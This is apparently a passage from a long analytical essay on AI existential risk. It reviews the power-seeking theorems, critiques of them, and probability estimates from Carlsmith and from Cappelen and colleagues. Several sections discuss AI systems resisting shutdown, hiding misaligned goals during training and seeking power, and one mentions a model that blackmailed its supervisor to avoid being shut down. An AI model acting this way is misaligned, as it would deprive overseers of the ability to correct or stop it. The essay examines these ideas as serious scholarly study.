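Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources and technology at much lower cost than we can. Gallow answers that a cost is something you don't want, so assuming the costs are low means assuming something about what the superintelligence wants. I think this is only partly right. One of Gallow's reasons for not trying to become a billionaire was the chance of failure, and a more capable agent is less likely to fail at most things it tries, whatever it wants.

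### What the power-seeking theorems count

During the Facebook debate, Alex Turner was working on theorems that tried to replace such examples with mathematics. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) start with a Markov decision process like the one in the coffee example but leave out the rewards, keeping only the states and the ways an agent can move between them. They then ask which actions would be optimal under different assignments of rewards to the states.

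In a small example, an agent can either shut down permanently or step into a corridor that leads to three other end states, A, B and C. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it enters. It cares only about its long-run average reward, so the reward for passing through the corridor makes no difference.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, they take a probability distribution over reward functions R. For each function they work out V(s), the highest total reward that the agent can expect starting from s, and subtract R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent has no control over that. Then they average:

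Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. The fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets whatever reward shutdown gives, which is 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. An agent in the corridor can still pick the best of three end states. The highest of three such numbers is 3/4 on average, so its power is 3/4. Stepping into the corridor therefore counts as seeking power, because it leads to a state where the agent has more power.

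To find out whether seeking power is usually optimal, Turner and colleagues shuffle the rewards among the end states. Four different rewards, say 9 for shutdown, 5 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, can be distributed among the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in six of them, so it is the best choice in one case in four. In the other 18, the agent does better by staying on.

The numbers don't matter, as long as they are all different. For every assignment that makes shutdown best, you can get three that make staying on best by swapping shutdown's reward with that of A, B or C.

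This is roughly what "most" means in the claim that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Formally, an inequality holds for "most" distributions over reward functions if, for every distribution, at least as many of its shuffles satisfy the strict inequality as satisfy the reverse. A tie is enough, although Turner and colleagues also give conditions that rule out a tie in every case. They acknowledge in a footnote that this definition weights every shuffle equally, whereas in practice people may be more likely to specify some than others.

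Each of the four end states is best in six of the 24 cases, so the count does not favour A over shutdown. Another state beats shutdown in the other 18 cases only because there are three alternatives to it. With n alternatives, shutdown is best in one case in n + 1. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of different outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards to those outcomes therefore favour staying alive, even though most of these ways are nothing like the game's real scoring.

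An agent that could have more power still doesn't always have good reason to seek it. In an appendix to the paper that introduced the theorems, Turner and colleagues describe a case that works like a choice between two roads. One road leads to three towns, and the other is a short cut to two of them. The longer road gives a driver more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but if each town is equally likely to be the best destination, the driver should take it only one time in three.

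Turner and colleagues are fairly careful about what they have established. They say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that real agents are rarely optimal. They are less careful when they write that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible", where "generally" again means for most shuffles of the rewards. They only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents.

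### When some rewards are likelier than others

Turner and colleagues say that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage seeking power under the conditions of their theorems. But they add that people do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

It is easy to see how much this matters in the small case. Suppose training makes each of the six assignments that favour shutdown w times as likely as each of the other 18. The probability that shutdown is best is then

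6w / (6w + 18) = w / (w + 3)

| w | Probability that shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 27 | 90% |
| 297 | 99% |

The environment is the same in every row, and so is the theorem. Someone who takes "most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown" to mean that an agent will probably avoid it has assumed that w is 1, or at least less than 3. (A w below 1 would mean that training makes matters worse, perhaps because developers reward systems for finishing long tasks.)

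Adding more end states may make shutdown less likely to be best, depending on how training works. If w stays at 27 while the number of alternatives rises from 3 to 99, the probability that shutdown is best falls from 90% to about 21%. But perhaps good training would produce a system that favours shutdown 90% of the time however many alternatives it has. We can't tell which of these is closer to the truth by counting reward functions.

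### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad raises three challenges to Turner and colleagues, the first of which he calls premise shifting. The theorems are about avoiding shutdown, but an argument for catastrophe has to show that agents are likely to pursue goals whose achievement would disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown would explain why we couldn't easily stop an agent that had such a goal, but it doesn't show that the agent has one. Seeking "power" in Turner and colleagues' sense doesn't show this either, because an agent can seek that kind of power in order to save the whales.

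This is right about what the theorems establish. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking policies tend to disempower others. But resistance to shutdown would be a serious problem even in a system that didn't aim to disempower humanity, since people may need to shut it down because of faults that nobody foresaw.

Thorstad's next challenge, the Dreamland problem, replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland has 97 states and the corridor still leads to only three, the best end state is in Dreamland in 97% of the shuffles. We should now expect agents to enter Dreamland and stay there, by the same reasoning that led us to expect them to avoid shutdown.

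If Turner and colleagues accept this, the danger they identified has an easy solution, because developers can teach agents about Dreamland. They could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but it means that we can no longer predict what an agent will do from the number of states. A defender would have to argue that the many outcomes available to a machine that stays on differ in ways it is likely to care about. That seems plausible to me, but it is an assumption about the machine's goals, and the theorems were supposed to need very few such assumptions.

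The remaining challenge is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Thorstad imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If we swap the numbers, we get someone who robs her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping has the highest value in only six of the 24 ways to shuffle the four numbers, just as with the four end states. Yet the extra options barely raise the chance that Thorstad will commit a crime.

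I find this persuasive as an objection to counting, although the comparison with a person makes it look stronger than it is. Thorstad's upbringing gave him his values, and we know from experience that most upbringings produce people who don't murder old ladies. We have much less experience with the values that machines end up with after training. The objection shows that w could be very large, but we have to look at training to find out whether it is.

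### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner himself came to think that the theorems were about the wrong thing. In an online exchange, a critic told him that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. The critic argued that the optimal policy for human reproductive fitness would probably have us born with vast knowledge, but that this does not help predict how people behave. Turner disagreed at first, partly because developers often use training methods that provably converge on the optimal policy eventually. He later wrote that the critic had been right and that ignoring this advice had been a serious error.

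He still finds the theorems interesting, but as results about the utility functions inside a system that makes plans. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. The distinction between utility and reward matters because a system may not want what its developers rewarded. A later version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* states in a footnote that the paper assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. The footnote adds that this is sometimes roughly true, as in chess with a reward for winning, and sometimes not.

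On this reading, the theorems support the claim that if a system plans, and its wants are spread evenly over the possible outcomes, it will probably avoid shutdown. This conditional claim depends on an assumption about what the system wants.

Defenders have tried in several ways to extend these results to real systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that agents don't have to be optimal for results of this kind. Their decision-making only has to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing what the agent is aimed at can change what it chooses. Suppose that for every setting of the goals that leads the agent to shut down, three changes would each make it stay on, and that no two changes ever produce the same setting. Then at least three times as many settings lead to staying on as to shutting down. Turner and Tadepalli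 found that many procedures are retargetable, including some that learn from experience. This answers the complaint that real agents are rarely optimal, but the result still gives every setting equal weight.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to take account of training. Their theorem, described in section 1, counts only goals that are compatible with what the agent did in training. They illustrate this with CoinRun, a game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin at the end of each level. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are both compatible with this training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

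The theorem works by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for an unfamiliar state that the agent can keep revisiting from its new situation. The swapped goal is still compatible with training, because training does not constrain the rewards of unfamiliar states. Suppose shutdown is worth 9, and another state is worth 2 per visit, with the agent's visits to it counting as four after discounting. Shutdown is then worth more than the repeated visits, 9 to 8. After the swap, shutdown is worth 2 and the visits are worth 36. If n states of this kind are available, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is three quarters when n is 3.

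This is a better argument than one about all possible goals, because it allows for what the agent learned in training. But it relies on several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar state openly. These include that the agent learns a goal, that every compatible goal is equally likely, and that rewards are never negative. The last assumption is important because many goals would favour stopping as soon as the job was done if every further step brought a negative reward, as it does under many reward schemes. They also assume that the agent can't return from its new situation to any it encountered in training, which describes a drastic change of circumstances rather than the ordinary operation of a deployed system.

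CoinRun is evidence for one part of the argument and against another. Training left the agent's goal open, and the agent competently pursued the wrong one. But it ran to the place where the coin had always been, rather than picking a goal at random from everything compatible with its training. This fits Thorstad's view, described in section 1, that systems carry what they have learned into unfamiliar cases, if imperfectly.

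*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also argues that training would favour dangerous goals. A system with a broad misaligned goal would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would therefore score highly in training, which would reinforce that goal. Once it noticed that training was over, it would seek power more directly. If this is correct, w could be well below 1 for such systems, and good behaviour in training would be poor evidence that w is close to 1.

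The mechanism is coherent, but it assumes that the system already has a misaligned goal and understands its situation well enough to hide it. A system that wanted to do what its supervisors asked would also score highly, and training would reinforce that goal too. So the argument explains how a dangerous goal could survive training. To conclude that training will produce one, we would also need a reason to think such goals would appear first or displace harmless ones.

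Thorstad doubts that agents will seek power. He grants that developers reward the wrong things and that systems learn the wrong goals. One agent, rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. But a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, and it would pose little threat. To cause a catastrophe, a system has to place far too little value on avoiding disempowering people, or so much value on something else that it outweighs this. Thorstad thinks that this is much less likely in systems that understand human language and morality. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up its research. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

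This shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, which a simple game-playing agent could not have done. But the result is weak evidence about what a system would do if it were pursuing a goal and had the opportunity, since a system can know that something is wrong and do it anyway. Experiments that let models act are much more informative about that.

### Agents with random desires

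Setting training aside, suppose a superintelligent agent's desires are random. Gallow finds that its rationality alone would then let us predict much less than Bostrom lists. In a one-off choice between two actions with different expected consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either. Infinitely many desires make an action better than its alternative, and infinitely many make it worse.

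One-off choices are a poor test of instrumental convergence, though, because the point of getting resources is to be in a better position later. When Gallow turns to sequences of choices, he does find that rationality makes some choices more likely. He finds that the agent will be biased towards keeping its present desires, towards actions that give it more choices later, and towards actions that leave less to chance.

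These biases can be small. Suppose an agent has three options, one with a certain outcome and two that are each a coin toss between two further outcomes. If its desires for the five outcomes are independent and follow the same bell curve, it picks the certain outcome about 37% of the time, compared with one third if there were no bias. Averaging two outcomes tends to produce a middling value, which is less likely to be the highest of the three. Gallow counts this as convergence only in a very weak sense, because the agent is still more likely to choose something else.

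Gallow denies that a bias towards having more choices is the same as a bias towards power. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer others to interact with. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. His finding about desires is open to dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

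In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He thinks the idea that agents converge on power contains an important truth, and tries to state it without relying on rewards or Markov decision processes. In his model, an agent is more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over final outcomes. Its desires are random in the sense that every outcome is equally likely to be the one it wants, no set of desires is ruled out in advance, and it isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

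Tarsney proves that if one option lets an agent do everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the wider option. If the wider option allows improvements in every direction, as an all-purpose resource such as money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would even accept a small risk to get it. With a little idealisation, survival is usually the wider option. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, while a surviving one could get the same result by doing nothing, or do something else if it prefers.

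Real choices are seldom like this, because most of them close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one random agents tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the agent has to choose between two abilities:

- It can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely.
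- It can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and dreads the fourth should rule out the fourth. It is then certain of a good result, whereas raising the probability of a good outcome to 1/2 would give it only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes should raise the probability of that outcome, because this gives it a 1/2 chance of success, while ruling out a different outcome gives it 1/3. Both abilities are kinds of power, and to predict which one an agent will choose, we need to know how many of the outcomes it would be happy with.

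This problem largely disappears for an agent that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of either kind can do better than that, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. So Tarsney finds the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Most of them would find it tempting unless their prospects without it were already very good or seeking it meant giving up a great deal. If future AI systems instead live among many rivals, as powerful people do now, and seeking power carries great risks, the thesis may be relatively little help in predicting what they will do.

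One agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power probably limits another's.

Tarsney writes that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power "would be more than enough to worry about". That is a fair point about expected harm, but his theorems give odds of that kind only for agents with random desires. He says he has not argued that real AI systems' goals will be anything close to random, and that these systems may have values that make them disinclined to seek power.

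## Multiplying conditional premises into a probability of catastrophe

One way to turn conditional claims into a prediction is to estimate how likely each "if" is and multiply the estimates. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this in a report he made public in April 2021.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with more power over people. For short, call them strategic systems. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise on the supposition that all the earlier ones are true:

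| By 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Probability that every row so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build strategic systems | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
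| Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the final figure to 5%. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good the future of human civilisation could realistically be.

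The multiplication is legitimate because it applies the definition of conditional probability again and again. For the top three rows, it is

P(1 and 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2|1) × P(3|1 and 2)

Carlsmith assumes each premise only after estimating how likely it is, so the final 5% estimate is unconditional. Someone who accepts all six figures has moved from conditional claims to a prediction without ignoring any of the conditions.

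Carlsmith's reasons for the figures show how much the suppositions matter. If developers have strong incentives to build strategic systems, and safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, then developers are probably building systems that would seek power, and somebody will be tempted to deploy them. Carlsmith thinks this makes a trillion dollars of damage much more likely. He stops at 65% partly because he expects smaller accidents to come first, and people may respond to them well enough. He is less sure that the damage would grow into the disempowerment of humanity, since a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

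In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note doesn't give new figures for the premises, but small increases would be enough. For example, 75%, 85%, 50%, 75%, 45% and 95% multiply to just over 10%, and each is at most ten percentage points above the original figure.

Evidence about one premise also changes the total by a definite amount. Someone who becomes certain that people can build strategic systems and have strong incentives to do so, but keeps Carlsmith's other 2021 figures, should put the risk at 9.9%. The estimate nearly doubles because that person has established part of the antecedent, even though their view of how such systems would behave hasn't changed.

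### The same figures without their conditions

Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance of AI permanently disempowering humanity if power-seeking systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage and the earlier premises are also true. His overall probability of disempowerment was 5.4%. A newspaper that reported the 40% figure as his overall estimate would exaggerate it more than sevenfold.

A reader who took all six figures as unconditional and multiplied them would still get 5.1%, but the reasoning would be wrong. AI systems can't disempower humanity by seeking power unless some of them seek power, so an unconditional 40% for disempowerment would already allow for the chance that none does. Multiplying it by the 65% for power-seeking would count that chance twice.

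The separate probabilities of several claims don't generally determine the probability that all of them are true. If we knew only six unconditional probabilities with these values, the chance that all six claims are true could be anything from 0 to 40%. It can't exceed the probability of the least likely claim, and it could be zero because two claims with a probability of 40% each might be incompatible.

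Thorstad removes the conditions when he restates Carlsmith's argument, and says so in a footnote. This doesn't weaken his criticism, because it concerns the reasons for expecting systems to seek power and uses no probabilities. But Thorstad's version of the argument is easier to attack than the original. Carlsmith's own figures imply only about a 14% chance that strategic systems will seek power and cause a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, so a critic who shows that this probably won't happen agrees with Carlsmith.

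### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then ask how humanity could survive, which requires one of the premises to be false. They describe four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
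- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some of these systems do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people can reliably detect them and disable them.

Either kind of plateau makes the premise about power false. Alignment and oversight instead make it false that powerful systems will destroy us.

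Cappelen and colleagues raise a difficulty for each story. Progress so far, and the money and talent behind it, are evidence against a technical plateau. A ban would need the agreement of countries and companies that are racing each other. Powerful systems may compete with people for resources and resist human control, which makes alignment harder. Oversight depends on fallible people and equipment, and small risks add up over time. With an invented risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one fatal failure in 3,000 years is about 26%.

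They think of the stories as layers of protection, so AI destroys humanity only if every layer fails. To find the probability of that, they multiply the chance that each layer fails, supposing that the earlier ones have already failed. They illustrate this with several imaginary people:

| Chance that each layer succeeds, if the earlier ones fail | Calculation | Probability of destruction |
|---|---|---|
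| Strong optimist: 90% | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist: 50% | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Pessimist: 10% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 65.61% |

The pessimist's risk of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ by only a factor of nine about whether each layer will fail. (Cappelen and colleagues write that the optimist thinks *survival* 6,561 times likelier, which is a slip. The optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.)

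They conclude that there is a significant chance of destruction, at least about 5%. The multiplication alone doesn't establish this, since giving each layer a 53% chance of working instead of 50% puts the result just below 5%. The conclusion depends on whether the difficulties they raise for the layers are serious enough to make that degree of optimism unreasonable.

Cappelen and colleagues' 6.25% and Carlsmith's 5% cover different outcomes and periods, so their closeness isn't evidence that either is right. Carlsmith considers catastrophes caused by power-seeking systems before 2070. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and include cases where terrorists misuse AI. They count a drastic, lasting fall in the human population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, as destruction, but they don't count AI merely taking political control. Their 6.25%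 also comes from assuming that each layer has a 50% chance of failing, not from estimating the actual chances.

### What the authors claim about alignment

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc points out that the alignment story is explicitly conditional: if people build extremely powerful systems, those systems won't destroy humanity, because doing so wouldn't promote their goals. He argues that nothing Cappelen and colleagues say seriously challenges this. A conflict between AI systems' goals and ours wouldn't by itself lead to destruction, so somebody has to explain how it could.

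Svarc also questions the evidence that today's alignment methods are inadequate. Cappelen and colleagues criticise a method that trains models on human ratings of their answers, citing a spreadsheet of almost 100 failures. He notes that half of those failures happened before the method existed. Another of their sources describes a model that had learned to ask the user at least one question before answering, even when it had all the information it needed. The model did fail to learn the intended goal, but that is very different from wanting to destroy humanity.

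Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never claimed that alignment is very unlikely, or that the difficulties they raise prove it will fail. They estimate the chance that alignment succeeds given that people develop extremely powerful AI, and the difficulties are reasons to lower that estimate. They say the argument about seeking power need only lower it by a few percentage points for their purposes. They also mention newer experiments, including one in which a model tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down.

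This is a much weaker position than the premise that extremely powerful systems *will* destroy humanity, and easier to defend. The effect of lowering the chance of alignment by a few percentage points depends on the starting estimate. If the chance of alignment falls from 90% to 85%, the chance that it fails rises by half, from 10% to 15%, and so does the final probability of destruction. If it falls from 50% to 45%, the final probability rises by only a tenth. So Svarc's objection makes the most difference to people who were already confident in alignment.

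### When AI never becomes extremely powerful

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that a technical plateau might not prevent a catastrophe. Some disasters happen suddenly because a few people control something dangerous, as in a nuclear war. Others build up gradually, as a financial crisis does when connected banks become more fragile until a shock brings them down. If governments, armies and companies came to depend on AI and grew fragile in a similar way, even systems of limited ability could contribute to a collapse.

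Let A be "AI becomes extremely powerful" and H be "AI destroys humanity". In their survival-story calculation, Cappelen and colleagues multiply P(A) by P(H|A). They treat P(H|not A) as zero, so the last term of the formula in section 1 drops out.

Suppose P(H|not A) is really 2% (an invented figure). The moderate optimist gives a 75% chance that one of the plateaus succeeds, so this adds 1.5 percentage points and the risk rises from 6.25% to 7.75%. The strong optimist is 99% confident in a plateau, so the same 2% raises the risk from 0.01% to about 2%, roughly a 200-fold increase. Anyone who relies on AI staying weak therefore needs to estimate the risk from weak AI especially carefully.

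Cappelen and colleagues answer that if AI slowly caused human extinction, it was powerful enough to destroy humanity, which means there was no technical plateau as they define it. This definition makes P(H|not A) zero, but it also makes a technical plateau less likely. To give a plateau a 90% probability, the strong optimist must be confident that scientific barriers will keep AI from ever being able to destroy humanity, even by wearing down institutions over centuries.

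Vredenburgh would also count a future in which competition with AI leaves people alive but miserable. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition leaves this out, though they doubt that AI systems competing for resources would reduce people to bare subsistence and then stop.

### When failures come together

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how easy it is to get the conditional probabilities wrong. Suppose somebody knows nothing about any of the layers, gives each a 50% chance and reaches 6.25%. Grossi notes that people will probably use AI to watch over AI, which works only if the AI doing the watching is itself aligned. If alignment fails, those methods of oversight fail with it. If they make up half of the 50% chance that we gave to oversight, only 25% is left, and the result becomes

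0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

Grossi calls this a roughly 33% increase, but it is 50%. He gets about 10.4% when he also removes oversight methods that amount to a ban on research.

The mistake is to use the chance of oversight in general where the formula requires the chance of oversight given that alignment has failed. As Grossi acknowledges, this isn't a flaw in the formula. His own figure depends on another guess, that methods relying on aligned AI make up exactly half of the total.

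The effect can be much larger when all the layers depend on something we are unsure about. Suppose you can't decide whether the strong optimist or the pessimist is right, and you give each of them a 50% chance. Taken on its own, each layer then has a 50% chance of failing, which is the average of 10% and 90%. If you multiply these figures as though the layers were independent, you get 6.25%. But there is a 50% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 50% chance that it is 65.61%, so the right answer is

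0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.6561 = 32.8%

Ignoring the correlation understates the risk by a factor of about five, because each failure is evidence that the pessimist was right. If the technical plateau fails, you should be 90% confident in the pessimist's view, which raises the chance that the cultural plateau also fails from 50% to 82%. If both fail, the chance that alignment fails is about 89%, and if alignment fails too, the chance that oversight fails is about 90%. Multiplying 0.5, 0.82, 0.89 and 0.90 again gives about 33%.

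Real layers plausibly share causes. Fierce competition between companies would make it harder to agree on a ban and leave less time for alignment and oversight work. Cappelen and colleagues say that the challenges to each story are structurally independent, but they admit that those facing alignment and oversight overlap.

Correlation can also work in the opposite direction. If a badly behaved system frightened governments into spending far more on oversight, the failure of alignment would make oversight more likely to succeed. Grossi describes a harmful effect, in which an attempted ban fails but research funding has fallen away in the meantime, so nobody has kept up well enough to control a powerful system when it arrives. An estimate that treats a ban as just one more layer of protection leaves out this harm.

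### Does adding steps force the number down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, calls a common misuse of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". Somebody lists many stages that an outcome has to pass through, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them into a small number. Ten stages at 90% each give 35%, and twenty give 12%, while twenty stages at 99% each give 82%. If the person would say 90% for almost anything that seems likely, the answer depends mostly on how many stages they list.

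Carlsmith acknowledges this danger, noting that people may be reluctant to assign very high probabilities and may fail to properly imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true. The example of the optimist and the pessimist shows the second mistake, which usually makes the product too low when the premises support each other.

But multiplying isn't a fallacy. Some outcomes do require many things to happen, and estimating the conclusion directly can hide how many. As a check, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* includes a version with three premises. Carlsmith gives them 65%, 35% and 20%, for a product of 4.6%, which is close to his original estimate. He also rewrites the premises as ways for things to go well and gets a matching answer. He doesn't think these checks do much to rule out bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

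The same trick can make an optimistic argument look stronger than it is. Since destruction requires every layer of protection to fail, an optimist can always think of another layer. Grossi considers adding one for "other survival stories" and giving it a 50% chance, which cuts the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 3.1%. Dividing that layer into four stories, each with a 50% chance, cuts the risk to 0.39%, even though neither step adds any information about AI.

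Pessimists can also reach a low probability of survival by dividing survival into many steps. If humanity must get through 30 dangerous periods and has a 95% chance of surviving each one, it has only a 21% chance of surviving them all. The argument by Cappelen and colleagues that small failures of oversight accumulate has this form. It is sound if later periods stay as dangerous as the early ones, but not if people learn from surviving several periods how to survive the rest.

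### Catastrophe by other routes

Another objection to multiplying Carlsmith's premises is that catastrophe can happen even if one of them is false. For example, somebody might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity when there was no strong incentive to. Carlsmith agrees that this makes his figure a lower bound, and suggests adding perhaps one or two percentage points for other catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. He leaves out cases in which people use obedient AI systems to do terrible things. Additional routes to catastrophe can greatly increase the total risk. Five independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a total of about 23%.

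People can also overlook routes to survival. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, gives the example of many superhuman systems with different goals, where each is prevented from taking over by the others. Humanity might then survive without a plateau, successful alignment or human oversight. Omitting this possibility from a list of survival stories makes the risk look too high, while omitting routes from a list of routes to catastrophe makes it look too low. Dung proposes using both methods, with survival stories giving an upper bound on the risk and routes to catastrophe giving a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

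This is a useful check, but the bounds are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. Someone who assigns far too high a probability to each of Carlsmith's premises will get a "lower bound" far above the true risk. The upper bound has other problems besides a missed route to survival, since Vredenburgh's slow collapse and the correlations in the previous example would both push the true risk above it.

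Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party, where you list the likely reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, and rarely miss one that matters. This comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is. Most people have seen many friends miss parties, so they know roughly what belongs on the list, but nobody has seen a civilisation live through the arrival of extremely powerful AI.

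### Do the numbers have any basis?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that probabilities of catastrophe from AI lack a basis. An insurer can count past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested laws. Forecasters of AI takeover have no past cases to count and no established theory to calculate from, so their figures rest on personal judgement. The product of six such figures still rests on personal judgement, however precise it looks.

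Carlsmith's own remarks support much of this. He gets about 1% when he gives his premises low but tolerable values, and about 40% when he gives them high ones. He says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he has in mind. He also warns that most of the people he talks to about AI risk already worry about it, as he does. The jump in his estimate from 5% to more than 10% in just over a year also suggests that the original figure was unstable, although people should change their estimates when they learn something.

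Agreement between estimates also does not show that they are accurate. Cappelen and colleagues say that their estimates fit well with surveys of AI researchers, but researchers who have read the same arguments may share the same mistakes. The usual test of a forecaster is whether events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Researchers can run that test on some of the earlier premises, such as whether people can build strategic systems at all, but not on the end of humanity. A forecaster who does badly on the testable premises deserves less trust on the rest.

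Grossi goes further. He thinks that because nobody knows how many survival stories are missing from the list, we probably can't give the risk a number or even a range, only a probability conditional on some view about the missing stories. His example does show that assigning 50% to whatever we haven't thought of is arbitrary, but we can still limit the risk without knowing about every layer. If somebody has good reason to put the chance that the four known layers all fail at 6.25%, an unknown fifth layer can only lower the risk of catastrophe from there.

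People who reject all the numbers still have to decide what to do. Carlsmith argues that our actions often amount to bets on the future, even if we never state a forecast. A government that does nothing about AI is acting as if the risk were too small to justify action. For some decisions, a range as wide as 1% to 40% is precise enough. It is enough to justify a precaution worth taking at any risk above 0.1%, but not to decide whether to take one that makes sense only above 10%.

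An overall probability may also be the wrong number for making a decision, because it already includes a guess about what people will do, such as whether governments will impose a ban and how hard developers will work on safety. Someone choosing between policies needs to know how likely catastrophe is under each one. Cappelen and colleagues make this point in a footnote. A person could put the overall risk at only 2% because they expect governments to regulate AI strictly, and it would be absurd to cite that 2% as a reason not to regulate it.

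## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, asserts the conditional in its title and doesn't multiply probabilities to reach it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. The book was a New York Times bestseller, so many people know the claim only from the title.

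### What the thesis says

The full thesis, which appears on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, has a longer "if" than the title. The antecedent has three parts:

- Some company or group builds a superintelligence. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes the book's description of a system that exceeds "every human at almost every mental task". No existing system qualifies.
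- The builders use "anything remotely like current techniques". Developers now grow AI models instead of writing them line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading the numbers.
- The builders understand AI about as well as people do now.

If somebody built a friendly superintelligence after a great advance in understanding, the thesis could still be true. But the word "remotely" makes the condition broader again, and the thesis doesn't specify how much would have to change before it stopped applying.

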